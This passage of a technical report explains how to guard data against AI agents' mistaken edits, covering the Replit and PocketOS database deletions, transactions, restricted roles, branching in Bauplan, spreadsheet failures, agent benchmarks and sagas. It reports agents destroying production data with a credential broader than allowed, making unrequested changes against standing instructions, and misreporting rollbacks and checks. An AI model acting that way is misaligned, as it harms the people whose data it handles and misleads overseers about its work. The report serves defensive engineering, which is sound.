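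Railway's web dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but the interface the agent called deleted it immediately. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still couldn't tell Crane whether they could help. In the meantime he restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The full data came back on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both sides as saying the recovery took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in contact. Crane's original post predates the recovery, so retellings that rely on it alone overstate the permanent loss.

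| | Replit | PocketOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards in place | Rollback that included the database | Separate staging environment; 48-hour delay in the dashboard; host's off-site backups |
| Safeguards missing | Separate development and production databases | Delay on requests from programs; a token limited to its purpose; a recent backup that the customer could reach |
| What the host changed | Separated the databases, gave the agent documentation, announced a planning mode | Extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions, delayed the deletion of backups, began reviewing how it presents token scopes |

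In the post, Crane demands changes from Railway and Cursor, such as confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, but announces no change to PocketOS's own practice.

Losses of this kind continued with newer models. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

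### Why transactions did not help

A database will commit a mistaken deletion just as it would an intended one. If an agent deletes every row in the payments table and the database commits the change, all four ACID properties still hold. Even consistency holds, since the empty table satisfies most invariants. No amount is negative, and debits equal credits because both are zero. A rule that every payment must refer to an existing invoice would stop the agent from deleting the invoices first, but not from deleting the payments and then the invoices.

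With autocommit on, the database commits each statement as soon as it succeeds, so the agent can't check the result first. Suppose the agent means to correct invoice 214 but leaves out the condition that selects it, so the statement sets every invoice to 1,450. If the runtime opens a transaction first, PostgreSQL reports how many rows the statement changed before the change is committed, and the runtime can roll back unless the number is one. This only catches errors that somebody has thought to check for. It won't stop an agent that mistakes the live database for a test database from committing a one-row change.

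Changing a database's schema (the definition of its tables, columns and types) can destroy data without a DELETE command. In screenshots that heise quotes, Replit's agent said it had run a command named "db:push". Commands with that name usually compare the tables described in an app's code with those in the database, then alter the database to match. This comparison may not distinguish a renamed column from one that was deleted and replaced. If the agent renames the column "amount" to "amount_due", the tool may drop the old column and its data, then create an empty new one. Invoice 214 would then lose its amount, whether that was 1,540 or 1,450. It is uncertain whether something like this emptied Lemkin's database, because the account of the command comes from the agent, which was also wrong about the rollback.

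PostgreSQL can run most schema changes inside a transaction, so it can undo an upgrade that fails halfway. MySQL commits automatically at each schema change, so a failed upgrade can stay half-finished. Neither database will stop an upgrade that runs without errors but drops the wrong column.

PocketOS's agent bypassed the database by asking the host to delete the disk that stored the database's tables and, normally, the log needed to undo changes. Permissions and rules inside the database don't apply to such a request, so only the host could have refused or delayed it.

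### Separate databases and limited permissions

Replit now gives each app two databases. As Replit describes the arrangement, the agent can change the development database but not the production one. For most apps it can still read live data through a replica, a read-only copy that follows the original with a short delay. Changes to the schema reach production in stages:

1. The agent changes the tables in the development database.
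2. When the user publishes the app, Replit works out the matching changes to production and flags those that could remove data.
3. The user can try the app on a temporary copy of production with the changes applied.
4. Replit applies the changes to the live database after the user approves them.

This separation would have prevented Lemkin's loss in the form it took. It still relies on the user at the last step, since Replit warns that a renamed column loses its data unless the user confirms that it is a rename. It also prevents some legitimate work, so it suits agents that build software better than agents that keep the books. Invoice 214 is live data, so an agent under these rules can't correct it, and the user has to switch on editing and type 1,450 by hand.

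PocketOS had also separated its environments, but this gave little protection because the same token worked in both. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

An agent that must change live data can use a restricted role, a database account with limited permissions. In PostgreSQL, the invoice agent's role could have permission to read the invoice table and update the amount column, but not to delete rows or drop tables. The database would then refuse any DELETE the agent sent. The role would still let the agent write 1,405 instead of 1,450 into invoice 214, or write 1,450 into every invoice it can reach.

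Some hosts don't offer this protection. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) explains that a credential for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, can't be limited to certain tables or made read-only. A restricted role also doesn't protect the data if the agent can find a credential with more access in a nearby file, as PocketOS's agent did. Railway's connection for AI tools reduces that risk. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the tool can access, and the tokens are short-lived and never stored on disk.

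Lemkin's instructions in capital letters and the safety rules in PocketOS's project were also meant to limit the agent, but they were only text for the model to read. Crane argues that enforcement belongs in the token system and in the code that handles destructive requests. His own case supports this, because the agent could recite the rules it had broken.

### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion, often called soft deletion, hides a deleted item immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway waits 48 hours before erasing a volume, and Replit waits seven days before erasing a removed production database. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the loss, so either delay would have been more than long enough.

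Developers can build the same delay into their own tables. Schneems' *How I Lost 17000 GitHub Auth Tokens in One Night* (2017) describes an accidental deletion of login tokens. The developer then changed the program to move old tokens into a second field instead of erasing them. Unused data accumulates as a result, and Schneems advises against a popular add-on that applies this method to whole tables.

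A delay is useful even where a person is supposed to approve deletions beforehand. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's built-in agent holds all destructive operations for the user's review. But in an unconfirmed report, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the Railway user johanstivenrengifo says that the agent was asked to analyse a connection error and instead deleted the database and its disk, then set up an empty database.

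Delayed deletion doesn't cover an overwritten value, which survives only in a log or a backup.

### Restoring to a point in time

In a point-in-time restore, the host starts a new database from an old backup, then replays the archived log up to a moment the user chooses, according to DBOS's *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy*. Stopping just before the agent's mistake leaves out the mistake and all later changes, including those made by other people.

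The later work can matter as much as the mistake. Suppose the payments database has this morning:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:00 | The agent corrects invoice 214 to 1,450, and also deletes 40 paid invoices that it takes for duplicates |
| 10:20 | A clerk enters invoice 230, for 600 |
| 10:40 | A payment run sends 2,000 for invoice 198 and marks it as paid |
| 11:00 | The clerk notices the missing invoices and restores the database to 09:59 |

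The restore brings back the 40 invoices and damages three other records:

| Record | Before the restore | After the restore | Correct state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 old invoices | missing | present | present |
| Invoice 214 | 1,450 | 1,540 | 1,450 |
| Invoice 230 | 600 | missing | 600 |
| Invoice 198 | paid | unpaid | paid |

The next payment run sends a second 2,000 for invoice 198, overpays invoice 214 by 90 and doesn't pay invoice 230 at all. The bank's records are outside the recovery boundary, so they no longer match the company's. PocketOS had the same problem on a larger scale after it restored its three-month-old backup. Its newest customers were missing from the database, but Stripe, the payment company, still had them on file and kept billing them.

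The clerk could avoid this by restoring the 09:59 data into a second database and leaving the live one running. Schneems describes this option at the hosting company Heroku, which creates a new database from the data at the chosen time. The clerk could then copy the 40 missing invoices into the live database and keep the rest of the morning's work. Someone has to decide what to copy and check for conflicts. If a colleague re-entered one of the missing invoices at 10:50, copying all 40 would create a real duplicate.

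On Replit, a point-in-time restore replaces the live data. Replit warns that the user can then restore to an earlier point but not a later one, so a careful user would export recent records first. Restoring a daily backup is less drastic because Replit keeps the current data, although only its support staff can recover that data. Code and production data also need separate restores, so restoring the database to a time before a column existed may break the app if its code still expects that column.

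Replit also keeps only seven days of history by default, though customers on the larger plans can choose 28. If the agent writes 1,405 and nobody notices until the quarterly accounts, a restore can no longer recover the old figure.

### Branches of the data

Copy-on-write branches, which BranchFS creates for files, also work for databases. fn2's *Forking Postgres in 300ms* describes creating throwaway PostgreSQL databases from a shared snapshot. Each takes about 300 milliseconds to create, and nine running at once used 454 MB of disk in total.

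The system deletes these branches after a test. If a schema change works on the branch, the developer has to run it again on the live database, which may have changed in the meantime. Bauplan, a data platform from Bauplan Labs, instead checks the branch and then merges it into the live data.

### How Bauplan publishes a run

Bauplan is a lakehouse, a system that keeps large tables as files in cloud storage and lets programs in several languages work on them. Most of the work happens in pipelines, where each step reads tables and writes a new one. A company's pipeline might clean the invoice table, add up the amounts for each supplier and then write a list of payments due.

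Lakehouses commonly store tables in the Apache Iceberg format, which makes each change to a single table atomic. Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, explain why this doesn't protect a run that changes several tables. If the run fails after the first step, the live data contains this week's invoices and last week's payment list. Each table is valid by itself, but a program that combines them produces meaningless results without any warning.

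*Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Montana and colleagues, 2026) describes Bauplan's remedy, which borrows its terms from Git. Every write creates a commit, a permanent record of which version of each table was current at that moment. The branch called "main" is production. Creating a branch copies no data, and neither does merging one, which only links main to files that the branch has already written.

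Every run, whether a person or an agent starts it, gets its own branch:

1. Bauplan creates a temporary branch from the target branch, usually main.
2. It executes the pipeline and writes each new table to the temporary branch.
3. It runs data tests and any checks that the user has defined on that branch.
4. If there were no errors, it merges the temporary branch into the target in one atomic operation and deletes it. After an error, it leaves the target unchanged and keeps the temporary branch for inspection.

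The main branch therefore receives all of a run's tables or none. In the invoice pipeline, if the second step fails, the main branch keeps last week's three tables, which are out of date but consistent with one another. The engineer can query the faulty table on the temporary branch to find the cause.

Bauplan also restricts what the code in each step can do. A step receives tables and returns a table, and the platform does all the reading and writing. PocketOS's agent deleted the files underneath the database. An agent can't do that from inside a Bauplan pipeline, because the code has no internet access and can't reach the storage directly.

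### Data contracts and the check before a merge

Many pipeline failures begin when one step changes its output and the next step can't handle the change. Sheng and colleagues give the example of a column that changes from whole numbers to decimals. The first step still runs, but the second fails because it accepts only whole numbers.

A data contract states what a table must look like. It lists the columns, the type of each one and whether a value may be missing. In Bauplan, the author of a step declares a contract for its input and one for its output, and the software checks them at three stages:

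- While the author is writing the code, a type checker on the author's machine catches obvious mismatches.
- Before the run starts, Bauplan compares neighbouring steps and rejects the plan if one needs a column that the other doesn't supply, or supplies in an incompatible type.
- After a step has run, and before anything is saved, Bauplan compares the actual data with the contract.

A step may convert decimals to whole numbers only if its code does so explicitly. A contract for the payment list could require every row to have a supplier and a whole-number amount. This would catch a missing amount, but not an incorrect amount that is still a whole number.

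The owner of the data writes a verifier to catch errors in the content. The verifier is a function that examines a branch and returns true or false. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) takes the idea from proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s for running programs from strangers. The recipient publishes safety conditions, the stranger sends the program with evidence that it meets them, and the recipient checks the evidence instead of trusting the sender. In Bauplan, the agent is the stranger, its branch is the evidence, and the branch can be merged only if the verifier returns true. An engineer can then review the branch, and this review is compulsory if the agent has no permission to merge into main.

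The method guarantees less than its name suggests. Original proof-carrying code came with a formal proof that covered every possible execution, while Bauplan's verifier is an ordinary test of one result. Tagliabue and Greco acknowledge that it concerns business context more than formal properties. A verifier for the invoice pipeline might require the payment list to add up to the total of the unpaid invoices. If the invoice table contained 1,405 instead of 1,450, both totals would be 45 too low and the check would pass.

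### What the prototype showed

Tagliabue and Greco tested the design by having an agent repair a broken pipeline with Bauplan's tools. The failure simulated a real incident from the release of NumPy 2.0, a numerical software package, when incompatible versions made programs crash. In a sample run with a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent read the logs, queried the tables, created debugging branches and changed the declared package versions. Other models did worse, and some, including GPT-5-mini, failed. Tagliabue and Greco report that even the failed attempts caused no disruption or unsafe behaviour in the lakehouse.

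They call this a demonstration of feasibility, not a benchmark, and give no success rates. Both work for Bauplan Labs, which sells the system. The result is believable, since a failed agent that can write only to its own branch can do little harm to production. But a version conflict is an easy case for the safeguards, because the program crashes and produces no plausible wrong data. A harder test would be a pipeline that an agent could "repair" by dropping the rows that cause the error. The output would then satisfy its data contract, and the missing rows could go unnoticed unless the verifier counted them.

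Sheng and colleagues looked for flaws in the design with Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for sequences of events that break its rules, and found one. A user's run fails after writing its first table, and Bauplan keeps the unfinished branch for inspection. An agent starts its own work from that branch, finishes successfully and merges into main. Production now contains part of a failed run, which the four steps should have prevented. This differs from the problems caused by merging individually valid branches, because the branch the agent started from was already bad.

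Hiding failed branches from everyone, as PostgreSQL hides aborted transactions, would close the gap. Sheng and colleagues hesitate to do this because an unfinished branch can be useful. If the first step was correct and took an hour, a corrected run could start from its result. They had not settled on a rule when they published the paper.

They also say that Bauplan is less suitable for frequent small updates, because each run has to create and merge a branch. This extra work is negligible for a pipeline that rebuilds large tables, but a payments database may handle many single-row changes a minute. A restricted role and a transaction that aborts unless exactly one row has changed would suit the correction to invoice 214 better.

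## Why are spreadsheets and documents harder to protect?

A database can reject a bad change no matter which program sends it, but a workbook has few rules about its contents, and a script can bypass most of them. Formulas add to the risk because changing one cell can alter results on sheets that neither the user nor the agent has looked at.

### What a workbook lacks

| | Payments database | Invoice workbook |
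| --- | --- | --- |
| Types | The designer can restrict the amount column to numbers | Any cell can hold a number, text, a date or a formula |
| Keys | The designer can require unique invoice numbers, and payments that refer to real invoices | Two rows can both claim to be invoice 214, and links between sheets are only a convention |
| Constraints | The database checks every write | Excel checks what a person types against validation rules, but not what a script writes into the file |
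| Commit | A group of changes takes effect together | A save stores whatever the workbook contains at that moment, finished or not |

Spreadsheet cells have no declared types, so Excel guesses what each entry is. For example, it turns the gene symbol SEPT1 into a date. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) describes a 2016 analysis of 35,175 Excel files attached to genetics papers, which found corrupted gene names throughout the literature. In 2020 the body that names human genes renamed some of them to avoid the problem.

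Without declared keys, an agent has to guess which columns belong together. *SheetCompass* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures how similar two columns' headings and sample values are, uses a language model to judge whether the columns are logically related, and links them if the combined score passes a threshold. Such a guess could wrongly link invoice numbers on one sheet to order numbers on another because both have three digits.

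Without a commit, a correction that touches several cells can be saved half-finished. If the agent has to change invoice 214 on one sheet and a typed summary on another, a save between the two edits stores an inconsistent workbook, and colleagues who have it open online may act on the first edit alone.

### Formulas and their stored results

A formula refers to other cells by position, and by default the reference is relative. *Kale* (Coblenz, Yim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sheet with an exchange rate of 1.37 in cell A2 and 20 US dollars in B2. The formula `=A2*B2` correctly gives 27.4 Canadian dollars. When the formula is copied down one row, it becomes `=A3*B3`, which gives 0 because A3 is empty. Writing the reference as `$A$2` makes it absolute, so copies still point to the exchange rate.

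Spreadsheet programs also rewrite references when the layout changes. Suppose a formula adds up B2 to B7 and someone inserts a row directly above B2. The formula now adds up B3 to B8, the same figures as before, and leaves out the new row. Coblenz and colleagues asked five graduate students to predict the result, and all five got it wrong.

An Excel file stores each formula with its last calculated result, so other programs can read the result without calculating it. A script that rewrites the file can erase these results or leave them out of date. Openpyxl, a common Python library for editing workbooks, doesn't calculate formulas. If an agent uses it to correct invoice 214, the file keeps the formula for the total but loses the stored result until a spreadsheet program recalculates it. A payment program that reads the file before then finds no total. If a tool keeps the old result instead,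 the invoice shows the corrected amount of 1,450, but the total still includes the old amount of 1,540.

A script can easily make a worse error by overwriting a workbook's formulas with their results. Openpyxl can open a workbook so that the script sees results instead of formulas, which is convenient for reading. If the script then saves the workbook under the same name, it replaces every formula with a fixed value. The totals look right at first but no longer update when the data changes.

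### How a loop deletes the wrong columns

*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run in which an agent had to delete every column whose heading contained "/description". Its script deleted each match as it went through the columns from left to right. Each deletion moved the columns to its right one place to the left, so the later column numbers no longer pointed to the columns the agent had inspected.

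Suppose the invoice sheet has three such columns, numbered 2, 3 and 5, and a script deletes those numbers in that order:

| Stage | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | Number | item/description | tax/description | Amount | bank/description |
| After deleting column 2 | Number | tax/description | Amount | bank/description | |
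| After deleting column 3 | Number | tax/description | bank/description | | |

The last deletion targets an empty column and does nothing. The script finishes without an error, but all the invoice amounts are gone and two of the three description columns remain. A script that checks each heading as it goes does less harm. After deleting column 2, it moves on to column 3 and so skips "tax/description", which has moved into second place. It doesn't delete the amounts.

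Deleting columns from right to left avoids the problem, because a deletion doesn't move the columns to its left. Chi and colleagues instead gave the agent a delete_columns tool, which deletes all the columns the agent specifies in one operation and handles the shifting. A similar tool fills a formula down a range and adjusts the relative references, which agents often get wrong when they write formulas as text.

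Chi and colleagues tested the specialised tools on a small model with four billion parameters. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 tasks taken from online forums, the tools raised its success rate from 15.6% to 19.3%, and further training raised it to 23.4%. A larger model may gain less, since it is more likely to write the loop correctly. With any model, though, the runtime can tell from a structured request, but not from a script, which columns will be removed, and can refuse if one of them contains the amounts.

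### Errors that predate AI

People make many of the same mistakes. Coblenz and colleagues asked 25 people, mostly students and young professionals, to write formulas and then rearrange the sheet without using generative AI. Twelve used Google Sheets and thirteen used Kale, a prototype that allows references only to single cells, whole rows and whole columns. Kale also gives every row a permanent identity, much like a database key, so a formula can still refer to a row after the row moves.

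The table shows how many people ended up with a formula that the rearrangement had broken. It excludes people whose other mistakes made this problem impossible.

| Change to the sheet | Google Sheets | Kale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding rows above and below a range | 58% | 0% |
| Adding a column beside a range | 83% | 85% |
| Adding rows for a new school class | 50% | 0% |
| Sorting rows | 56% | 0% |
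| Sorting rows that contain named cells | 78% | 0% |
| Moving rows | 30% | 20% |
| Copying a formula down | 0% | 0% |

Coblenz and colleagues designed the tasks to trigger the errors, so these rates don't describe everyday work. Kale's advantage in overall correctness was not statistically significant. The study does show that people often miss the damage. None of the seven Google Sheets users whose named cells went wrong after a sort fixed the error. An agent faces the same hazard when it adds an invoice below the last row that a total covers. Referring to a whole column avoids this in ordinary spreadsheets too, as a few of the Google Sheets users discovered.

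Thorne and Collins studied what happens when such errors go unnoticed. They cleaned and classified 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 in an archive kept by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG). Formula errors account for 35, data-entry errors for 19 and mistakes in moving or rearranging data for 17. These ordinary errors make up 71 of the 121 incidents and occur in every period.

In 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left the minus sign off a $1.3 billion loss, which turned it into a gain and changed the estimated payout to shareholders by about $2.6 billion. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund disclosed a loss of about $92 million from a mistyped date. In 2026 Sutter County in California received $80 million too much education funding because a row had shifted in an Excel file. The county noticed and returned the money.

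The hidden data category has grown most clearly, from one incident before 2010 to eight since 2020. In the most serious case, hidden rows in a British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants. An agent that emails the invoice workbook to the supplier could similarly disclose other suppliers' prices stored on a hidden sheet, even if every figure is correct.

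The archive contains only failures serious enough to become public, so it can't show how common each error is. But it does show that spreadsheets were already easy to break before agents began editing them, and that rolling back to last month's workbook may restore an error a person made years ago.

### Correct cells in a wrong workbook

*SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026) tests agents on 321 business tasks, most of them in finance. On average, a task's workbook has 11.8 sheets, and the agent must change 593.5 cells. Twenty finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours preparing the tasks and the correct workbooks. The agent has up to 50 turns to run shell commands, view sheets and submit its result.

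For every task except charts, the benchmark reports two scores. One is the share of target cells, those that needed changing, that end up with the right value. The other counts a task as correct only if every cell in the workbook matches the experts' version, including those the agent had no reason to touch. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall results:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Target cells correct | Whole workbook correct |
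| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completing a template | 97 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Building a financial model | 100 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 100 | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| Drawing charts | 24 | not applicable | 62.5% of criteria met |

Its overall score was 34.9%, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 26.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 23.7%. The gap between the two columns has more than one cause. A financial-modelling task has about 1,165 target cells on average, so an agent that gets 90% of them right still leaves more than a hundred wrong. Unintended changes outside the target cells also make the whole workbook fail, and the scores don't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

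In one task, the agent had to correct font colours in a 13-sheet valuation model of the software company Atlassian. The model used blue for typed inputs, black for formulas and green for links to other sheets. The agent interpreted this convention correctly but carried out a general audit instead. It made 13 changes, mostly unrequested corrections to formulas, and skipped the recolouring. In one cell that needed only a blue font, it changed the value from −0.3 to 0.3. Its standing instructions were not to alter cells that already contained values unless explicitly told to.

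An equivalent change in the invoice workbook would turn a credit note of −90 into a charge of 90 and raise the total by 180. Every cell would still contain a valid number, and every formula would still work.

An agent can damage finished work even when it changes only empty cells. In another task, the agent filled blank cells in a banking model with textbook formulas that referred to the wrong rows, and only 3 of 73 target cells were right. Filling the blanks also caused errors elsewhere, because some existing formulas had relied on them counting as zero.

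On a subset of 30 tasks, none of the four spreadsheet add-ins tested beat the leading models running with the benchmark's own tools. Claude for Excel did best of the four, with 15.4%.

These scores come from models of early 2026. The top entry on SpreadsheetBench's leaderboard is dated 26 March, and newer models would probably do better. Results on the original SpreadsheetBench are much higher. Google reports 70.48% for Gemini in Sheets on the full set. In July, *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reported 91.25% on 400 verified tasks for an agent built by the spreadsheet company GRID. But the original benchmark compares only the cells where the answer belongs, so an agent that corrects invoice 214 and ruins invoice 215 can still get full marks.

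### DELEGATE-52 and the round-trip method

Measuring damage to a document normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and hiring experts to produce one is expensive. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this by pairing each editing task with its inverse. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original. The model does each half in a separate session, so it can't refer to the original when merging the files.

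The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python programming. It has 310 working environments, each with a real document, five to ten pairs of edits, and some related files that the model doesn't need. In the main experiment, 19 models each made ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, without anyone correcting their work in between.

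For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that extracts a document's contents and scores how well they match the original. In a recipe, 200 g of butter and 0.2 kg count as the same, while a change from 200 g to 800 g lowers the score sharply. Because some errors lower the score more than others, a loss of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the lines are wrong.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
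| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models, all tested in spring 2026, lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a field if it keeps at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it without loss.

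About 80% of the total loss came from a few large failures, in which a round trip lost at least 10 points. At least one such failure occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it, which is harder to notice. A reader would spot a missing page in a ledger more easily than invoice 214 listed as 1,540 again.

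Losses were greater in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of a 1,000-token document but only 59.9% of a 10,000-token document (tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words). Removing the irrelevant files raised its score in the main experiment from 71.5% to 77.8%. With repeated tasks and 100 edits, the score fell to 58.7%, though the decline slowed.

Tools might be expected to help, since an agent that changes one line with a search-and-replace command doesn't have to write out the whole document again. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse:

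| Model | Without tools, after 20 edits | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% |

The tools made the models read two to five times as much text, and long inputs tend to reduce accuracy. The models also often rewrote files directly instead of using code to make precise changes. Laban and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that a short program could complete, so the result doesn't show that tools are useless for simple edits such as correcting one invoice. They also used a basic set-up and didn't test other companies' models with tools.

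Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later clarification from the research team, describes the benchmark as a stress test. The benchmark does not measure general ability, success at the task or benefit to users, and its basic tools don't represent commercial products. According to Microsoft, such products can reduce the damage with verification, specialised tools and human oversight. That is plausible, but the clarification includes no measurements of the reduction.

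The models have also improved quickly. In the first table, the score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, with sixteen months between the two versions. The 25% figure is therefore a poor estimate for models released since. The finding that errors accumulate when nobody checks between edits will probably remain true for longer.

The round-trip method, one kind of invariant check, can also miss errors because it tests only whether the original content is restored. One of the accounting tasks converts amounts to euros and back. If a model uses the same wrong exchange rate both ways, the original figures return and the score is perfect, even though the euro amounts were wrong.

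### Protecting a workbook

An agent should work on a copy. Chi and colleagues give every run its own folder with a copy of the workbook. Before the runtime replaces the original with an accepted copy, it has to check that nobody has edited the original in the meantime. Users can restore earlier versions of a file in Google Sheets, and in Excel if the file is in Microsoft's cloud storage. As with a database restore, this removes colleagues' later edits from the current version.

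The runtime should then recalculate the copy and check for error values before anyone accepts it. It should use the same program that people will use to open the workbook. Chi and colleagues chose Microsoft Excel because substitutes can give different results. One Python package they considered supports 483 of Excel's 536 functions.

The next step is a cell-level diff, which lists changes to values, formulas and formatting separately. An ordinary text comparison is little use on a compressed Excel file. Suppose the agent corrects invoice 214 and also replaces the formula for total tax with a number:

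| Cell | Before | After | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C15, invoice 214 | 1,540 | 1,450 | The requested correction |
| C40, total amount | =SUM(C2:C39), showing 98,640 | Same formula, showing 98,550 | A consequence of the correction |
| D40, total tax | =SUM(D2:D39), showing 9,412 | The typed number 9,412 | A collateral change |

Comparing displayed values would miss the last change, because the figure is the same. In the Atlassian task, the runtime could have rejected any change to a value or a formula, since recolouring requires neither.

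A diff that compares cells by position becomes unreadable if the agent inserts a row at the top, because every row below appears to have changed. Matching rows by invoice number solves this if the numbers are unique. A good diff also treats =A2*B2 in row 2 and =A3*B3 in row 3 as the same formula, since both multiply the same two columns in their own row. A cell-level diff still won't show damage outside the cells, such as the loss of drawn shapes that can occur when openpyxl saves a workbook.

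The runtime should produce the diff, because an agent can misreport its own checks. In one of the benchmark's charting tasks, the agent said it had confirmed from the file that all four data series were present, although its search had found nothing.

Reconciliation compares a result with an independently obtained figure. Correcting invoice 214 should reduce the total by 90 and leave the number of invoices unchanged. If the total falls by 150, the agent has changed something else. This check misses errors that cancel out, such as adding 50 to one invoice and taking 50 from another. Comparing the total with the payments database or the supplier's statement is a stronger check, because the agent's edit to the workbook doesn't alter those records. Thorne and Collins cite a transfer of A$10.5 million by the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com that went unnoticed for seven months because no check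 compared the payment with the intended refund.

Protected ranges can stop a change before it happens, but only if the protection applies to the route the agent uses. Excel's sheet protection stops a person from typing into a locked cell, but not a script that edits the file through openpyxl. To protect an Excel file's formulas from the agent, the runtime has to withhold general access to the file and provide a tool that writes only to permitted cells. Google Sheets enforces protected ranges on its servers according to the account that makes the edit, so the agent needs its own restricted account, as it does with a database.

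Fewer of these checks work on documents, because a letter or contract has no formulas to recalculate and often no total to reconcile. A program can still extract every amount, date and name from both versions and list the differences, much as Laban and colleagues do when they score a document. That would catch 1,450 turning into 1,540 in the letter that confirms invoice 214, but catching "payable within 30 days" turning into "payable after 30 days" requires a word-by-word diff and an attentive reader.

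## Can one transaction cover files, databases and actions that cannot be undone?

The correction to invoice 214 spans a workbook, a payments database and an email, and no checkpoint or database transaction covers all three.

Databases can commit together using two-phase commit. A coordinator asks each participant whether it is prepared to commit. A participant that answers yes can no longer abort on its own. If they all agree, the coordinator tells them to commit, and if any refuses, they all abort. PostgreSQL can take part, but an Excel file can't, because it is only a file, with no program to answer the coordinator. An ordinary mail server can't either, since it accepts or rejects a message and has no way to guarantee acceptance in advance.

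Agent runtimes therefore have to combine weaker methods, and the right one depends on the kind of effect.

### Which effects can be undone, and which can wait

Mohammadi and colleagues adapt Gray's distinction between undoable and "real" actions to agents by asking whether a later action can reverse an effect and whether the runtime can postpone it. Their system, Atomix, uses three main classes:

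- Reversible effects, such as database writes, happen immediately. If the transaction aborts, the runtime compensates for them. Refundable purchases also belong here, although cancelling one may cost a fee.
- Bufferable effects, such as writes to local files, wait until commit. An abort discards them before they have happened.
- Irreversible effects, such as emails and bank transfers, wait behind a gate that opens only on commit.

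The class depends on the circumstances as well as the tool, as the invoice shows:

| Effect | Can it be undone? | Can it wait? | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the workbook | Yes, from a saved copy | Yes | Edit a copy and replace the original at commit |
| Change the payments row | Yes, until a payment run uses it | Yes | Hold the change, or make it now and keep 1,540 on record |
| Tell the supplier the amount | No | Yes | Hold the email until commit |
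| Ask the supplier which amount is right | No | No, because the agent needs the answer | Send it first, as a separate transaction |

While an email waits at the gate, the agent receives only an acknowledgement that the email is queued. That is enough for a notification, but an agent that needs a reply before continuing would wait forever. It has to send the question, finish that transaction and start another when the answer arrives instead.

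### Sagas

In 1981 Gray gave the example of a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel. Each booking is a complete transaction with another company, so the travel agent can only compensate for it by cancelling. Gray proposed logging the name and details of the cancellation for each completed step, so that the system could run the cancellations if the customer called off the trip.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed such a model, the saga, in 1987. *Sagas* (Salem, 2018) defines it as a sequence of transactions, T1 to Tn, each with a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn. Either all the steps commit in order, or the first few commit and the system runs their compensations, normally in reverse. If T3 fails, for example, the system runs C2 and then C1. Each step is atomic but the whole saga isn't, because other people and programs can see the result of a step as soon as it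 commits.

| Step | Change | Compensation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | Set the workbook cell to 1,450 | Put back 1,540 |
| T2 | Set the payments row to 1,450 | Put back 1,540 |
| T3 | Email the supplier | None, beyond a second email |

If the mail server rejects the message, the runtime restores the row and then the workbook. If the agent had sent the email first and the database update had then failed, the supplier would have been told about a correction that never happened. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* therefore divides a saga at a pivot, or point of no return. In this example, the email is the natural pivot. Steps before the pivot need compensations, while steps after it must be idempotent so that the system can retry them until they succeed.

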